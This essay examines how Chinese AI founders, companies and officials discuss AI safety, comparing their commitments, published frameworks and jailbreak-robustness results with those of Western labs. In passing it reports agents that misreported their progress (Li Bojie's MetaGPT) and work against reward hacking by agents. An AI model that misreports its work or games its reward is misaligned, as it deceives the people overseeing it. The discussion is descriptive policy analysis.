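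Political caution is a weaker explanation for silence about AI risk in general. Zhou was able to tell a Beijing publication that loss of control was inevitable. In Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026) ("A conversation with Gong Ke"), the scientist Gong Ke says that AI development and safety must go together, that demanding absolute safety should not halt development, and that failing to develop would be the greatest insecurity. He wants regulators to adapt quickly and engineers to build ethical rules into their designs. A founder could repeat all of this on stage without appearing to oppose the government. Criticising a particular rule or official would be riskier, so caution may explain some of the silence about regulation even if it does not explain the silence about loss of control.

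Founders may also leave regulation out because they see it as routine. China already has binding rules for many AI services, and a company can hand the paperwork to its lawyers. An audience that wants to know how Manus works would not expect to hear about compliance. This explanation is plausible, but nothing in either transcript shows whether the founders find regulation too dull to mention or are reluctant to discuss it.

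Some founders are less worried about losing control, and a few say so openly. Dai Wenyuan, founder of the AI company Fourth Paradigm, thinks that AI will remain controllable for the foreseeable future and that people spend too much time on distant dangers, according to Futu News' *AI is still controllable for a predictable period of time*. But Dai also says the nearer threat is humans using AI to destroy other humans, which is also a catastrophic risk and one he thinks people neglect.

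Some Chinese AI scientists are also concerned about AI risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this concern to a small group in the late 2010s and notes that senior Chinese figures took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and in a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The views of a small group of scientists are weak evidence of what the typical founder thinks. Some founders may take the problem seriously but give it little attention, as Li did in his two-hour broadcast. He explained the paperclip argument and thought the problem worth studying, but spent nearly all of the time on how to make agents do more.

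## Comparison with Western labs and the readings of outside analysts

A fair comparison matches Chinese founder events with Western founder events, and Chinese model companies with Western ones. Comparing a GeekPark broadcast about agents with an Anthropic safety policy would be unfair, because a product talk and a policy document have different purposes.

### Founder events

The American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital holds an annual event called AI Ascent where, as at AGI Playground, founders and researchers talk to one another at an investor's invitation. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025) summarises the event of 2 May 2025, held seven weeks after GeekPark's broadcast with Li Bojie. More than 100 people attended, and the speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mike Krieger of Anthropic. The summary covers business models for agents, the race to build data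 centers, industry-specific applications and open source. Pat Grady, a Sequoia partner, advised founders to "go at maximum velocity, all of the time." The summary does not mention safety, alignment or regulation.

An organiser's summary omits most of what people say, and Sequoia held some sessions off the record. Founder Park's invitations are similarly incomplete, and they also leave out safety. Sequoia's summary would wrongly suggest that Anthropic has no interest in safety, and Founder Park's invitations are equally weak evidence that Chinese founders have none. A single Western event cannot establish how often safety comes up at such gatherings, but it gives no reason to think that Founder Park's focus on products is peculiarly Chinese.

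### What the model companies promised

Model companies have made formal commitments, which are easier to compare. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to safety commitments. Signers promised to publish a framework defining which risks they consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and the Carnegie Endowment cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. MLex (2025) reported that by February 2025 the British list included several more Chinese companies, among them MiniMax.

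China's industry wrote its own version in December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Its 17 initial signers included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek and MiniMax also signed, but the English text lists them as "Beijing DeepQuest" and "Shanghai Xiyu". Fourth Paradigm and 360 signed too, although their founders disagree about whether people can keep AI under control. Moonshot and StepFun, whose founders spoke at Apsara, are not on the list.

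Carnegie Endowment points out that the two sets of commitments use similar language about testing models for severe threats and disclosing their limits. The Chinese commitments include appointing someone responsible for safety, testing models before release, and studying "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. But they have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model, so a company could honour them without deciding which risks would make it stop.

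In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, helped release an expanded framework. According to Secrss (2025), the new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most advanced models.

Analysts disagree about how well Chinese companies have kept these promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. It also noted that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of Chinese commitments. A reader replied on the AI Frontiers page that this "second round" was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they carried out the first round. The reader may be right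 about the Chinese commitments, but such disclosures don't satisfy the Seoul promise to publish a framework that sets limits. The American podcast host Nathan Labenz says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a July 2026 trip, that the Chinese signers' frameworks still had not appeared.

### What they have published since

Labenz also reports a review of ten major Chinese companies by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety and governance organisation. It found that five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not necessarily with every new one. Labenz had the impression that established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent do more of this work than start-ups, which are trying to catch up. He suggests several possible reasons, including that large companies have more to lose and can more easily afford the work.

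Some Chinese developers did more in 2026. The briefings listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking by agents, and Moonshot's limits on Kimi's hacking skills. ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin, its Chinese short-video business. But most of the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is finding, generating, cleaning and checking the quality of training data. The department's name alone does not show how much effort goes into preventing serious harm.

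Western companies have published more, but their documents have also drawn criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but says some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. It calls Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and notes its commitments to third-party audits. Labenz, however, says Anthropic has largely abandoned the firm commitments in its earlier policy, under which particular capabilities would trigger particular safeguards.

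Interviews with company heads are a poor substitute for these records. The Future of Life Institute finds that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differ from their companies' commercial behavior and positions on legislation. Chinese founders' interviews can instead understate their companies' safety work. Liang Wenfeng says more about how to reach AGI than about how to control it, yet DeepSeek has worked on preventing reward hacking.

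Tests of the models themselves also show a gap. Concordia AI plots capability and safety scores for 47 advanced models. Closed models, which are mostly American, generally score at least as high on safety as on capability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, generally score lower on safety than on capability. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, likewise finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to trick into breaking their rules, followed by Gemini and Grok, and then Chinese models.

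Labenz argues that much of the gap would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were left out of the comparison. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, but Concordia's and Gleave's results support his ranking. He also points out that Chinese apps often have a separate filter that deletes an answer while the user is reading it, so testing the model alone can make a Chinese service look less protected than it is. This matters less for open-weight models, because users can download them and run them without the filter.

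### Why the vocabulary differs

Writers on existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, influenced the founding of some Western labs. Altman said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of these writers, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Employees who joined later adopted these writers' vocabulary. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies* that "AI safety" in Washington usually refers to a fairly specific community. Its members expect AI to surpass human abilities and worry that the result could be catastrophic.

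China has few of the privately funded nonprofits where this community grew up, and universities do most of the comparable work. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues exchange estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really do that. Founders may use this vocabulary even less. In The Cognitive Revolution's October 2025 interview *Chinese AI*, Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, says Chinese entrepreneurs talk less than their Western counterparts about when AGI will arrive. He thinks they care more about technological self-sufficiency, useful products and profit.

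Chinese companies may still be aware of the Western debate. Labenz learned that one large Chinese technology company uses an agent to read American discussions of AI safety and report on them every day. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the researcher Jeff Ding notes that Chinese policy writers cite recent foreign work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. A Chinese engineer may know the Western arguments well and still describe safety work as quality control or security.

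The double meaning of anquan also affects institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* names the leaders of the working group on AI anquan at TC260, a major Chinese standards body. The group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who has called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agents, human-like companions, data security and personal information, which English speakers might assign to several different professions.

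In China, AI safety also covers political content. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* disputes a claim by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that China cares about the same AI safety risks as the United States. It points out that Communist Party definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the tests set by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator.

### How Chinese rules affect what founders say

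China requires companies to test consumer AI services before release and to label AI-generated content. A provincial office reviews a service first, followed by the national regulator, the CAC. Labenz says that in 2023 the authorities held back chatbots for about six months while they wrote standards, and that companies now deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily. Safety for a Chinese founder therefore often involves a regulator who can delay the product.

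Founders also have reasons to discuss the rules with officials before discussing them on stage. Companies persuaded the government to drop a requirement that AI output always be accurate, after explaining that they could not promise it. Similarly, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules on AI companions, issued in April 2026, dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet, but banned virtual partners and family members for minors.

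Labenz suspects that Chinese companies regard setting safety standards as the government's job, and that publishing their own might seem presumptuous. This is his guess about why the Seoul frameworks never appeared. It could also explain why a founder says little about safety to other founders.

The explanation works better for some risks than for others. Founders can point to detailed rules on chatbots and labels, but Sheehan says he has seen no binding rules that require safeguards against catastrophic risk. A company that waits for the government to set a standard for those safeguards may therefore have none to follow.

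### Wang Huanchao's case against "value alignment"

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, rejects the term "value alignment" as a "pseudo-concept" in an essay translated by the writer Zilan Qian. Wang starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and cannot be reduced to one measure. Wang says companies attempt this reduction when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because the training compresses ethical judgments into preferences.

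Wang then asks who speaks for humanity. In practice, a few private companies on the American West Coast write values for everyone, which Wang calls "value ghostwriting". Those values also shift, because people who write with AI every day may start to share its idea of good writing, and the system then changes the people it is supposed to learn from. One model can talk to hundreds of millions of users, and no single person has comparable influence over it.

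Wang concludes that much of this work is "alignment theatre" which, like some airport security, reduces anxiety more than danger. Wang would replace it with public deliberation and have companies disclose who drafted their documents on AI values, how they settle conflicts between principles, and how much money and computing power they spend on alignment. Wang would also drop "AGI" and "superintelligence" from public debate and focus on problems that people can already observe.

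Qian, who sympathises with parts of the essay, thinks it is too harsh on alignment researchers. She also doubts that governments can wait for visible harm before acting, since AI develops faster than policy. She suggests that Wang's complaint that alignment training makes models less capable may be a particularly Chinese concern, because money and computing power are scarcer in Chinese labs than in American ones.

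The best reply to Wang is that alignment includes a narrower problem than choosing humanity's values. Li Bojie's MetaGPT agents misreported their progress, and people can recognize that as a failure without settling the conflict between liberty and equality. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking addresses the same kind of problem. Wang's own proposal also depends on solving it, because engineers would still have to make the system follow what the public decided after deliberating.

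This reply does not answer Wang's question about authority. The question also applies in China, where the regulator decides, through its tests, some of the values chatbots must follow. Wang works for a company's research institute and is not a founder, so the essay is evidence that this criticism circulates in the Chinese industry but not of how many founders share it.

Labenz asked several people whether anyone in China was working on a "Confucian constitution" for AI, comparable to the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values, and found no such project. One professor told him that the present generation are engineers who never studied traditional philosophy. According to Labenz, Chinese safety researchers mostly prefer clear rules and reliable compliance to giving an AI a character of its own.

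### Western labs disagree too

Western AI companies disagree about open-weight models, so Chinese founders' views cannot be compared with a single Western position. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than a hundred other organisations backed an open letter in favour of such models. Anthropic did not sign and issued a more ambiguous statement. Supporters argue that criminals will obtain open-weight models anyway and that defenders need them too. Critics worry mainly that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

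OpenAI's public position on this question is closer to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's than to Anthropic's. Labenz thinks Chinese officials are comfortable with open weights partly because they believe they could force cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model. That would not help other countries, where few governments have such power.

### What outside analysts infer

Several analysts, including Tse, Sheehan and Labenz, have tried to judge from public statements and visits how seriously China takes AI safety. Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three prominent researchers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo, two specialists in Chinese technology policy, discussed Shanghai's 2026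 World AI Conference (WAIC) in the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026).

| Analysis | Evidence | People it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Logogram | Chinese speeches, interviews and papers | Scientists |
| Singer and colleagues | Dozens of interviews; hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents | Scientists and policy advisers |
| Brian Tse, on The Cognitive Revolution | Policy documents, opinion surveys, Concordia's work with labs | Officials and scientists, with some remarks on entrepreneurs |
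| Matt Sheehan, on AI Proem | Policy documents, conversations and risk-ranking exercises with experts | Officials and policy experts, with some remarks on companies |
| Nathan Labenz, on The Cognitive Revolution | Two weeks of anonymous conversations, public events, Concordia's reports | Researchers, officials and companies |
| Sinica Podcast | A visit to WAIC and President Xi Jinping's speech there | Officials and safety specialists |

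The evidence of concern is strongest for scientists. Logogram describes Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who wrote in 2015 about machines surpassing the human brain and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. Logogram finds such scientists' views broadly reasonable but sometimes vague, and notes that Huang's academy has produced little safety research. It rejects the suspicion that the scientists' warnings are a show for foreigners, because many of the warnings come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Founder Park's conversations are useful evidence for the same reason, since they too are meant for people in the Chinese industry.

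Singer and colleagues likewise see genuine concern among the experts behind CnAISDA. They are more doubtful about the government's motives and think it supports the association largely to gain a place in international discussions. CnAISDA represents China abroad and does not test models itself, although some of its member institutions do.

The analysts agree that Chinese officials now talk more about catastrophic risk, but they give this talk different weight. Tse points out that China's national emergency plan now lists AI risks alongside natural disasters and cybersecurity threats. Sacks and Triolo discuss Xi's unusually extensive remarks on safety at WAIC, where he called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Labenz considers these remarks stronger than anything a prominent American politician has said. He accepts that "control" may partly mean control of society,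 but thinks this reading is incomplete.

Sheehan is more cautious and sees a large increase in rhetoric and awareness without comparable action. His view fits a report from a state-affiliated think tank, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That position may be changing, since Concordia reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

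The analysts say least about founders. Tse's remark about entrepreneurs is a general impression from someone who works with Chinese labs, and Labenz's account of start-ups comes from people he does not name. Sheehan is fairly confident that Chinese companies test for safety much less intensively than OpenAI or Anthropic, but he calls their work "quite opaque". He thinks less intensive testing is normal for companies behind the frontier, which expect others to meet the most advanced risks first.

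Some of the agreement among these analysts comes from shared sources. Labenz takes many of his figures from Concordia, which Tse runs, and both Labenz and Sinica's host rely on Sheehan's annotated translation of Xi's speech. None of the six analyses presents Founder Park's conversations as its evidence, and no other published analysis appears to. Their conclusions about scientists and officials are therefore no substitute for a study of the founders who speak at Founder Park's events.
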